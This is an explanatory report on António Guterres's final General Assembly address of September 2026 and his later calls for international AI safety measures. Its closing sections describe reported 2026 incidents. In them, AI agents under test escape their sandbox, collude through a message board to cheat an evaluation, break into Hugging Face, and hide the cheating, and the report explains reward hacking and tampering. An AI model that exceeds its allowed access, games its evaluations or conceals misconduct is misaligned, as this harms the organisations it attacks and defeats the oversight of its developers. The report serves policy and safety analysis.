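# Guterres's call for AI regulation in his final UN General Assembly address, September 2026

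## What happened at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026?

António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) since January 2017, gave his last address to the General Assembly's general debate on 22 September 2026. The Secretary-General opens this yearly series of speeches by national leaders. Guterres used part of his address to ask governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The rest dealt with wars, poverty, the climate and the condition of the UN, and he presented all of these as one question about who holds power and how they use it.

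The September speech was Guterres's last to the general debate, where presidents and prime ministers make up much of the audience. Headlines called it his last Assembly address, which is slightly imprecise. The Secretary-General also speaks to the Assembly each January about the year's priorities, and Guterres had already done that "for the final time" (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's General Assembly Remarks on Priorities for 2026*, 2026).

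In government discussions of AI, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "Compute" means the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems.

### What the UN can order and what it can only ask

Under the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, the Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrative officer. He runs the staff, sends envoys, mediates between governments and speaks in public. He has no vote in the Assembly or the Security Council and cannot make law. His strongest formal power is probably Article 99, which lets him bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace.

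Guterres used that article in December 2023, over the war in Gaza, and what followed illustrates how the UN's main organs differ. Two days after his letter, the Security Council voted on a draft resolution demanding a humanitarian ceasefire. Thirteen of its fifteen members voted in favour, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then passed a similar demand by 153 votes to 10. The fighting went on, and no state had broken a legal duty merely by ignoring the Assembly's vote.

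General Assembly resolutions on world affairs are recommendations, so even a unanimous vote telling AI companies to report accidents would create no new legal obligation for any company or government. The main exceptions concern the UN's internal matters, such as its budget and each country's share of it. A large majority still carries political weight because each of the 193 member states has one vote, and governments sometimes copy a resolution's language into their own laws.

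Security Council decisions are binding because all UN members agree, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry them out. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Council mostly acts on particular conflicts, but it has occasionally imposed duties on every state. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all countries to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council might legally be able to make a comparable decision on AI if it found a threat to peace, but the United States, China and Russia would all have to refrain from vetoing it.

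In an interview on 17 September, Guterres told the Associated Press (AP) that the Security Council's paralysis had created an environment of impunity, as Lederer reported in *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (2026). As examples of powerful countries flouting the UN Charter, she cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the attacks on Iran by the United States, which, like Russia, holds a veto on the Council.

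Treaties are the third route. A treaty can go into far more detail than a resolution and can provide for inspections, but it generally binds only the states that join it. For example, 122 states voted to adopt the text of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a UN conference in 2017, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined.

The address of 22 September had no legal force of any kind. Whatever Guterres wanted on AI, governments would have to do it.

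### The speech

The wording of the speech comes from press accounts, not an official UN text, and the accounts differ in places. Some differences are trivial (one AP story garbles a quotation that another prints correctly), but a couple matter more.

Guterres opened by saying, "The fault lines in our world are widening. Cracks have become canyons," according to *The world must govern power through law, not force* (2026), a report by SAnews, the South African government's news agency. He called war, inequality, climate shocks and technological disruption "chapters of the same story", which he said was about power.

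He then described three shifts in who holds power. First, new centres of economic, political and technological influence are emerging among states. Second, governments are losing power to private corporations and individuals. He called this second shift an "extraordinary transfer of power", according to *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), an AP report carried by ABC News. Third, humans are handing power to machines through AI and autonomous weapons. The second and third shifts overlap, since private companies build most of these machines. Guterres argued that the institutions meant to govern all this still reflect the power arrangements of an earlier era.

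The first shift leads to a world with several great powers instead of one or two. Guterres called this shift irreversible and said it could go well or badly. He called the bad outcome the "great fracture", a phrase he had used in earlier years, in which the world splits into two rival blocs, each with its own economy, technology and security system. He called the good outcome "networked multipolarity", in which many centres of influence depend on one another and accept the same international law. To get there, he said, superpowers would have to recognise "that their power isn't so super". According to Lederer and Peltz's AP report, *UN leaders' meeting convenes with secretary-general calling for 'world built on interdependence'* (2026), he added that "military power alone cannot secure peace".

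In the body of the speech, Guterres went through what he called "four great tests of power". The AP listed them as war and peace, climate, AI and inequality. SAnews and two other outlets put inequality second and AI last. It would be a mistake to read either list as a ranking of dangers.

He named the Middle East, Ukraine, Sudan and Myanmar when he spoke about war and peace. He asked for compliance with the orders of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, concerning Gaza, and warned that Israeli settlement building in the West Bank threatened a two-state solution, as Channel Africa reported in *Guterres warns humanity faces four defining tests of power*. He also condemned the full-scale invasion of Ukraine by Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, as a breach of the UN Charter, according to Mahmud (2026), *Guterres Warns World Faces Four Defining Tests of Power*,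 in the newspaper The Bangladesh Today.

On inequality, Guterres spoke mostly about finance. He wanted faster debt relief for developing countries, stronger development banks, and fairer access to Special Drawing Rights, a reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund issues to its members. He conceded that countries would miss most of the UN's 2030 goals on poverty and development. He also announced that the UN had reached gender parity across its senior leadership, headquarters and professional staff for the first time.

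On climate, he said the world was almost certain to pass 1.5°C of warming, the limit governments had set as a goal in 2015. He asked governments for national plans to move away from fossil fuels, and asked rich countries to triple the money they give poorer ones to adapt. He found some hope in the growth of clean energy over the past decade.

Turning to AI, Guterres returned to the theme of power. He argued that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly shape the balance between countries, as territory, industry and finance used to. *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026), published by the South African technology site ITWeb, reports that he called this new power "highly-concentrated" and said it was moving faster than anyone's understanding of its consequences. He said the danger was "technology without accountability" and that AI's own developers were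 sounding the alarm. Cold War rivals had found ways to avoid nuclear catastrophe, and he wanted the leading AI countries to show the same urgency by sharing safety information, pacing development responsibly and working towards an AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. He also said that children should not be test subjects for unregulated systems and that machines should never make life-and-death decisions.

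Mahmud wrote that Guterres called for "binding" international cooperation on AI, but that word appears to be the reporter's interpretation. None of the quotations in Moyo, SAnews and the AP contains it, and asking states to "work towards" a framework is much weaker than asking them to sign one.

Guterres named "three existential threats" at a press conference on 16 September, according to UN News in *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). They were runaway AI (his phrase for AI that advances or acts beyond human ability to govern it), the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. The AP's report of the address opens with the same three threats, but in the reporter's own words. Its direct quotation from the AI passage is milder, with Guterres urging rivals "to manage shared existential risks". The speech clearly included the idea of existential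 risk but, judging by the quotations, the list of three came from the press conference the week before.

He ended with the UN itself, calling the absence of permanent African seats on the Security Council "unjust and indefensible". Changing that would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which two thirds of member states must ratify, including all five permanent members, so any of the five can block it. He also pointed to two reform efforts under way, the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement that member states adopted in 2024, and UN80, his own programme to make the organisation leaner and more effective. He summed up the whole address by saying that "the power of law must prevail over the law of power".

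### The audience, the money and the succession

The Assembly's 81st session had begun on 8 September under a new president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, as UN News reported in *‘This is not 1945’* (2026). The general debate ran from 22 to 28 September, and its official theme began with the words "Restoring trust".

Nearly 130 world leaders came to New York, according to the Reuters report *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping did not, and neither did the leaders of India, Germany and South Africa. A country whose leader stays home can still send a minister to speak, so a leader's absence is weak evidence about policy. Still, any arrangement among the countries with the most advanced AI would need China, and its president was not there for Guterres's appeal. Donald Trump attended and spoke about an hour after Guterres, offering a very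 different view of power and of AI.

Slodkowski reported that delegates gave sustained applause to three parts of the speech: the defence of a two-state solution for Israelis and Palestinians, the demand that "polluters must pay" for climate change, and the call to reform international institutions. His list did not include AI. Applause is a crude measure, though, and Guterres has pressed those three causes before the same audience for years. AI was not a fringe subject that week, as the Security Council was about to hear from industry leaders.

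By the time Guterres asked governments to give the UN more to do, the United States, its largest funder, had slashed its funding, and major powers were increasingly going around the organisation. The United States said at the end of 2025 that it would give $2 billion for UN humanitarian aid, against as much as $17 billion in earlier years, according to Dutch Caribbean News in *UN chief’s last annual speech slams world leaders for lack of cooperation*. Those voluntary contributions for relief work are separate from the compulsory dues that pay for the UN's regular budget, so the drop does not translate directly into fewer staff for something like AI.

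He also had little time left to follow up, since his second five-year term ends on 31 December 2026, 100 days after the speech. Under the Charter, the General Assembly appoints a successor on the Security Council's recommendation. In practice, the Council decides. Its members hold secret straw polls, marking whether they would encourage or discourage each candidate, until one has enough support and no permanent member is opposed.

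By 22 September the Council had held three such polls on eight contenders, and the AP reported that no clear successor had emerged. This was not unusual, since in 2016 the Council held six polls, the last on 5 October, before settling on Guterres. The next Secretary-General's term starts on 1 January 2027, and the Charter does not oblige the new officeholder to keep pressing Guterres's September requests on AI.

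## What did Guterres ask governments to do about AI?

Guterres made most of his AI requests on 22 September in two short passages. In the first, he addressed only the countries leading AI development, which he did not name but which are chiefly the United States and China. He said they "must share information on emerging safety risks", cooperate in testing AI systems and develop common safeguards, according to Slodkowski. In the second, he asked all the assembled leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards an AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. He made a separate demand about children. In the passages that reporters quoted, he set no deadlines or penalties and did not say how powerful an AI system must be for the requests to apply.

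### Requests to the leading AI countries

Companies run most of the tests on AI systems and see most of the failures. The US or Chinese government would therefore have little to share about AI risks unless companies reported what they found, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

The two governments would also have to agree on what to report. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) escaped the sealed environment where its developer was testing it, and staff shut it down before it did any damage, one country might log this as an incident and the other as a successful test. Guterres came closer to addressing this question on 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls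 for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The escaped agent would presumably count as a near miss.

Two of the AI figures who briefed a Security Council meeting the day after Guterres's speech proposed more detailed versions of the same idea. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, proposed a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked for fast ways to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators could warn one another.

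The channels would need to be secure because a good description of a weakness also helps anyone who wants to exploit it. The United States and China accuse each other of hacking, so each would probably hold back the most useful details. They might still tell each other what kind of failure occurred and what fixed it.

A warning is also of little use to a country with nobody to act on it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

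Cooperation on testing could mean that government testing bodies, often called AI safety institutes, share methods and results, or that they examine the same model before its release, with the power to delay it. Guterres's September wording fits both. In Bridgetown he spoke of comparable evaluations and shared terminology, according to the Chinese-language report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). That suggests something closer to the first, lighter option, in which each country runs its own tests but others can interpret the results.

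Testing shows what a model can do, while safeguards limit the harm it does. Safeguards include filters that block help with biological weapons, security that stops thieves from copying a model, and a reliable way to switch it off. Guterres did not say which safeguards he meant. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested at the September Council meeting that countries begin with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This looks like the easiest place to start, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans the weapons. But a government's promise not to misuse AI does not stop a private customer from misusing a company's model, so the government would also have to make rules for the company.

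### Pacing, and the case against voluntary pauses

Guterres asked leaders to advance the conditions for "responsible pacing," his phrase for matching the speed of AI development to the ability to manage its risks. He did not ask them to start pacing AI.

The best clue to which conditions he meant is his press conference of 16 September, where he spent nearly half his remarks on AI, according to UN News. He said countries needed a shared understanding of when increasingly powerful systems might require stronger safeguards or additional measures. Putting this into practice would require a specific trigger. For example, governments could agree that once a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, its developer may not sell it until outside testers have checked its safeguards. Guterres did not propose such a trigger. He also did not say who would decide that a model had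 reached it, whether the developer would have to stop training or only delay the release, or who could let work resume.

The phrase is also ambiguous because governments can match the two speeds by slowing AI down or by getting better at safety. Guterres told reporters in Bridgetown that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", which sounds like a speed limit. But allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he said in the same briefing that the aim was not to stop innovation. A speed limit is also hard to apply without a way to measure that capacity.

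By mid-September, some leading AI developers were themselves calling for a slowdown. Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not address the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and uneven, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

These are three separate defects. If one company stops training its next model and its rivals carry on, the world gets much the same AI a few months later, and the most cautious developer has fallen behind. UN News took "isolated" to mean limited to a few countries, and the same reasoning applies there. If every company promises to stop but nobody can check, each has reason to suspect the others, and suspicion alone may end the pause. If a pause covers only some kinds of work, investment will move to the rest. A pause on very large models, for instance, would make small and efficient ones more attractive.

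Guterres concluded that governments had to step in, because their first responsibility is to protect their citizens, including from AI threats. They also had to coordinate, because the risks cross borders. He said that if people think AI should slow down once it becomes too risky, "we need more than good intentions". This statement was conditional, so he was neither calling for a pause nor ruling one out.

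The argument is strong, but voluntary pauses have worked before. In 1974, biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody inspected the laboratories, yet researchers appear to have complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. That field was small, relied heavily on public money and had few products to sell. Frontier AI companies have customers, investors and rivals, so Guterres is probably right about them. His objection is weaker against voluntary steps that do some good even if only one company takes them, such as publishing safety test results.

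The United States was meanwhile relying on a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. American technology executives whom President Trump hosted in September agreed to follow it, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story, The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Even if its contents are good, the code is isolated in Guterres's sense because it covers only American companies.

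### The AI Risk Management Framework

Guterres used the name to mean an arrangement among states. It is an unfortunate choice, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary guidance for organisations under the same title in 2023.

In September he said almost nothing about what the framework would include. According to allAfrica, the Bridgetown version included common safety measures and testing methods, clear standards, minimum transparency rules, independent evaluators and overseers for advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. He had separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to provide that help.

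Three days before the summit, Gill described the legal form: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He called it a framework that countries could use to build up their own AI safety infrastructure. So the likely result is an agreed set of methods and minimum practices that each government applies through its own laws and agencies. Guterres also accepted that no single model would suit every country. This flexibility should make agreement easier, but it is in tension with his statement in Bridgetown that the world needs "a common foundation for AI safety". If every government picks the parts it likes, a developer can move to the country with the lightest requirements.

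Independent oversight is the hardest part to design. Neither China nor the US would regard an overseer appointed by the other's government as independent, and an overseer funded by company fees might not be independent of the companies. Guterres did not say whether he had in mind a UN body, a network of national institutes or private auditors. Any overseer would need access to the models, people able to test them and a way to protect trade secrets. A framework that is not a treaty cannot force a company to give access, so national law would have to require it or the company would have to consent.

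Guterres went further on timing in Bridgetown than in New York. AFP quoted him asking states to develop the framework "within the next year". But allAfrica, which carried the UN's own news report, quoted a softer line from the same day, in which he called on them to "begin discussions". The quotes can both be accurate if the talks start soon. A year would be quick by UN standards. Guterres proposed the Global Digital Compact, a set of common principles for digital technology and AI, in 2021, and member states adopted it in 2024. Nearly eleven of the twelve months would fall under his successor, whom he said he would advise on the need to control AI properly.

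The summit did not commit any state to the framework. Its organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, and its call to action mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. AFP's reporter considered international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI.

### Children

Guterres was most specific about children, though the details predate the September speech. An AI Child Safety Pledge, which Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, proposed in Geneva on 6 July, has three rules for any system a child can reach:

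- No company should deploy such a system without safety testing specific to children and independent oversight.
- No company should let its AI generate sexual images of children, and companies must find any such images, take them down and report them.
- If a child seems to be in distress, the system must stop and put the child in touch with a person who can help.

The first rule would require independent testing of most consumer AI products, because children can use almost any free chatbot unless companies check ages reliably. The second is the least controversial, since many countries already outlaw these images. The third would be difficult to carry out. Software would have to recognize from a conversation that the user is a child in distress, then transfer them to a helpline with someone on duty who speaks their language. Many countries have no such service. False alarms would also be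 common, and a child who is cut off mid-conversation may not call anyone.

Guterres did not define "child", name the independent overseers or set penalties. The rules apply to companies, so the role of governments would be to write them into law. Without a law, a pledge has some of the same weakness he found in voluntary pauses, because a company that spends months on child safety testing can lose young users to one that does not. In Geneva he also stressed that globally harmonised rules on AI must put children's safety first, according to GDN Online.

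### Did he ask for regulation or only for cooperation?

News agencies summarised the September speech differently. Reuters put "AI curbs" in its headline and wrote that Guterres had urged leaders to "regulate" AI. The Associated Press wrote in its headline, which ran on ABC News, that he "urges leaders to cooperate".

The AP was closer at the international level, where a government could do everything Guterres asked without accepting any new legal duty. On autonomous weapons, by contrast, he urged states to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). He made no comparable request about civilian AI in September or November.

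"Regulate" is still a defensible word for what he wanted governments to do at home. He objected to children using "unregulated systems", and he had said on 16 September that governments must assume their responsibilities. It is hard to see how they could do so without binding rules for companies. "Curbs" is the least precise of the three words, because only responsible pacing would clearly hold AI development back, and he only asked leaders to prepare the ground for it.

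Guterres's proposal for a voluntary framework can be reconciled with his dismissal of voluntary pauses. He objected that the pauses would be isolated, unverifiable and uneven, and a treaty would not automatically fix any of those problems. A treaty without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers. A non-binding arrangement could work better if both countries joined and allowed outside checks. But they would also find it easier to leave when the checks became inconvenient, and Guterres did not explain what would keep them in.

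Two other leaders did suggest a form of enforcement in Bridgetown. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept AI security principles before entering markets. Neither idea requires a treaty, but they work only if the buyers are too important for companies to lose. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little leverage on its own, but a large group of countries setting the same conditions would have much more.

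### The Security Council speech of 24 November

The day after Bridgetown, Guterres spoke at a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. His AI requests were firmer than in September. He wanted countries to agree on "common baselines" for frontier AI, common methods for evaluating and checking its risks, and matching safeguards, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

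A baseline is a minimum that every frontier system has to meet, so governments can hold developers to it, though Guterres did not say what the minimum should be. Common methods also go beyond the September request, because two countries can cooperate on testing while using quite different tests, but not once they have agreed on a method.

He also said that accountability must reach the companies that build these systems. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, and said the world had held the makers of those technologies to account. Regulators certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and a drug company must show trial evidence before it can sell a medicine. A similar system for AI would require a licence before release, which goes far beyond the framework that Gill had described four days earlier. Guterres may have meant only that companies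 should be held responsible after their systems cause harm.

Very little of this was new. Guterres had asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of evaluation in Geneva in July, and had made the aviation comparison there in almost the same words. The September speech was softer than the July one, and in November he returned to the July wording before the Council, whose decisions are binding. He said it had a special duty to keep competition over technology from destabilising peace, but Xinhua's account contains no request for a binding decision on frontier AI.

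### An example: two rivals test one model

To see what common methods of evaluation would require in practice, suppose the United States and China agree to test each other's frontier models before release, and an American company has just finished training one.

They first need to decide which models count. The obvious measure is the amount of computing used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. That threshold is simple to write down, but the two governments would have to revise it regularly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. They also have to define "release". If the company can use a new model internally for months without testing it, the agreement won't cover some of the risks that worry people most, such as the model escaping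 its developer's control.

Next, the two countries choose what to test for. Hacking and biological weapons are likely candidates because both countries could be victims. But a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains information about building one and reveals what the testers know. Each side might therefore keep its questions secret and share only the scores, but then neither can judge how good the other's test is.

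The scores depend heavily on how the test is run. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a certain hacking task on each independent attempt. If the tester allows ten attempts instead of one, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. If the two governments have agreed that anything above 20% is too dangerous, the same model passes the one-attempt test and fails the ten-attempt test, though nobody has cheated. The agreement has to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, how long it can run, and whether testers get a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

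Access to the model is probably the hardest point. Chinese testers could do the most thorough job with the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. But sharing the weights would mean giving away the model, so neither the company nor Washington would agree to it. The testers could instead send questions to the model on the company's computers, but the company could then see the questions, and the testers would need proof that they were examining the same model that customers would get. American officials testing a Chinese model would have to trust the Chinese company in the same way.

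The two governments need a rule for what happens when a model fails a test. If both must approve every release, each gets a veto over the other's industry and will be tempted to use it for commercial reasons. If the results are only advice, the company can ignore them. A compromise would leave the decision with the company's own government but require it to explain in writing, before release, why it was allowing a model that had failed. Companies also update their models often, so someone has to decide which updates call for a new test.

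The two countries could first make a much smaller agreement. Each would test its own companies' models for hacking ability, using a procedure they had written together, and send the other the scores. Neither would have to give foreign testers access to the models or share secret test questions, but each would have to accept the other's scores without verifying them.

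## Why did he call AI an existential threat?

Guterres asked for testing, safeguards and pacing because he counted AI among the gravest dangers facing the world. His "three existential threats" were runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality, and the inclusion of inequality is the best clue to what he meant by "existential".

### What "existential" means here

Researchers who study such dangers use the term strictly. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human extinction qualifies, as does a permanent collapse of civilisation. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

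Inequality doesn't fit this definition. ABC News reported that in his speech of 22 September, Guterres described it as billions of people going without food, clean water, education, decent work or health care. That is terrible, but extreme inequality has existed for thousands of years and humanity has not died out. One could argue that inequality is indirectly existential because it breeds conflict and makes it harder for countries to cooperate against other dangers, but by that reasoning corruption would also belong on the list.

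Guterres was probably using "existential" broadly, as politicians often do, for dangers that could ruin the future of whole societies. Leaders of low-lying island states, for example, call climate change existential because rising seas could leave their people without a country, even though humanity would survive. Guterres had given the Assembly a similar list in January 2025, when he said that war, inequality, the climate crisis and out-of-control technology could at worst "upend our very existence".

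With AI, he seems to have had the strict meaning in mind as well. On 22 September he asked AI rivals to manage "shared existential risks" as the Cold War powers had, and nuclear war is a standard example of an existential risk in the strict sense. Other people at the UN were more explicit. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said on 7 September that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" if left unchecked, as Raja reported in *UN: Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat* (2026). Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel with Yoshua Bengio, said in July that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", according to UN News (2026).

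"Runaway" is ambiguous too. In Geneva in July, Guterres said that AI was "advancing at runaway speed" and that even the people building it could not keep up with its deployment. This complaint is about pace, and it could be true even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. "Runaway" can also mean loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Fast deployment probably makes loss of control more likely, but evidence that AI is being deployed quickly is not evidence that people are losing control of it.

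Guterres listed the three threats without ranking them. UN News puts AI first in its account of his press conference, while the AP puts climate first in its summary of the speech. He gave AI more than an equal share of the press conference, but it was also the subject that had changed most that summer. In the speech he called the climate crisis in many ways "the most profound intergenerational power imbalance of all", but that is a claim about fairness between generations, not about which threat is most dangerous.

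### The incidents of 2026

Before the summer of 2026, the case for worrying about losing control of AI rested mostly on theory and staged experiments. Then OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Developers run such tests in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. OpenAI's agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

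*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's own timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. That averages one action every 25 seconds, which conventional hacking software could easily exceed, so the number alone isn't very informative. It is more unusual that no human directed the individual steps.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published the findings of their investigation in late August. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had used a message board to cheat together on the task they were being tested on. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face to get the answers. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity. One of its teams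 had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face made the break-in public.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. Until then, nobody outside OpenAI knew where the attack had come from, and Hugging Face had reported it to the police as it would an ordinary crime. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered the attack the first real-world case of loss of control, though its immediate consequences were limited. In a post quoted by Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets". The company found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or software supply chain, but at that point it was still checking whether they had touched partner or customer data.

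OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests similar to OpenAI's. The Anthropic cases make it harder to blame the incidents solely on one company's faulty setup.

The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases arose in cybersecurity tests, which makes them less alarming. The developers had asked these models to break into things. A model that then breaks into the wrong thing has ignored a boundary, which is serious, but it would be stranger and more worrying if an agent asked to book flights started hacking.

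### The Scientific Panel's brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September, the day before the general debate opened. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines how the agents came to pursue goals that conflicted with human intentions, and whether the same mechanisms could do more harm in more capable systems. It relies on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research, so its factual account is only as complete as those sources.

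The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. At OpenAI, the goal was apparently a high score by any available route, the capability was skill at hacking, and the environment was a sandbox with gaps. Bengio said the three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". That is slightly overstated, since the episode began inside a company's test and became real when the agents left it.

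The Panel traced the misaligned goals to training. Developers train models partly by scoring their attempts at tasks and reinforcing whatever scores well. The trouble is that a high score and a good job can come apart in two ways:

- In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the ten inputs used to test it and returns the ten expected answers, without solving the general problem.
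- In reward tampering, a model interferes with the scoring process itself. The same model might edit the file that records whether its program passed.

If training rewards either of these often enough, the model can learn to look for loopholes in general. According to the Panel, the agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

The Panel's default interpretation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. It was more concerned that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and then hide it. Better sandboxes would address much of the first problem but might not address the second, because an agent that understands a safeguard may be able to plan around it.

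The Panel was more confident about the past than the future. It did not predict severe loss of control or estimate how likely it is or when it might happen. But it did not treat that uncertainty as reassuring, and said that stopping these agents did not show that humans would keep control of more capable ones. Its press release makes one much bolder claim, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and UN News put it at the top of *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). That conclusion is hard to draw from a case in which, on the Panel's own default reading, OpenAI had neglected basic precautions.

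The brief came out as an advance unedited version. A few days later, Ahmed (2026) questioned the Panel's independence in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, citing its links to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic.

Seven months before the brief, a different group of more than 100 experts published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 30 countries and international organisations supported. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also warned that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

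The two assessments differ less than they seem to, partly because they define "loss of control" differently. The February experts used the term only for cases in which people would have great difficulty regaining control. The Hugging Face incident doesn't meet that definition, because the company detected and contained the intruder. It arguably meets the Panel's definition, because OpenAI failed for weeks to constrain agents on its own computers. Bengio led both assessments, so where they agree, they aren't fully independent opinions.

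A scale may be more useful than either definition. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, describes warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of control. On a scale like this, the 2026 incidents can be a real failure of control and still be far below the highest level.

### From a break-in to human extinction

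The full argument that AI is an existential threat in the strict sense has roughly seven steps. The first four rest at least partly on observation, and the last three are forecasts.

1. AI systems are becoming more capable. This is observed. Saxe, an expert whom Scientific American interviewed about the incident, said that models had become powerful enough for failures in testing to spill into real systems.
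2. Developers are giving them more autonomy. This is also observed. In February, Bengio picked out the rapid rise of agents that work for extended periods as a notable change since the previous year's safety report, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).
3. Training sometimes gives them goals that nobody intended. Researchers have observed this in the narrow form of reward hacking. Whether a model can acquire a lasting goal that it carries from one task to the next is much less certain.
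4. People fail to notice in time. OpenAI's missed warnings are a clear example, though one company's lapses don't tell us how good oversight is elsewhere.
5. As agents improve, they will get better at evading safeguards faster than people get better at building them. This is a forecast, and it depends on how much effort goes into safety as well as on the technology.
6. Some agents will keep operating even when governments and companies are trying hard to shut them down. This is a forecast. They would need computers to run on, a way to pay for or steal them, and enough copies to survive the loss of some.
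7. The outcome will be extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. This is the most speculative step. The agents would have to be able to kill nearly everyone, perhaps with an engineered disease, or take over systems that people cannot live without, and they would need some reason to do it.

The incidents of 2026 mainly support steps three and four. They give some support to step five, because these agents got past safeguards, but the failure of weak safeguards is poor evidence about what strong ones could do. The incidents provide almost no direct evidence about the last two steps.

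Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes this distinction and classes the case as misbehaviour. To help classify future cases, the post asks whether the agents would have tricked Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers, whether a smarter version would have covered its tracks, and whether it would have resisted being turned off if that meant a bad score. The Panel later found that the agents tried to conceal their cheating, which partly answers the second question, although concealing cheating is very different from hiding in order to survive.

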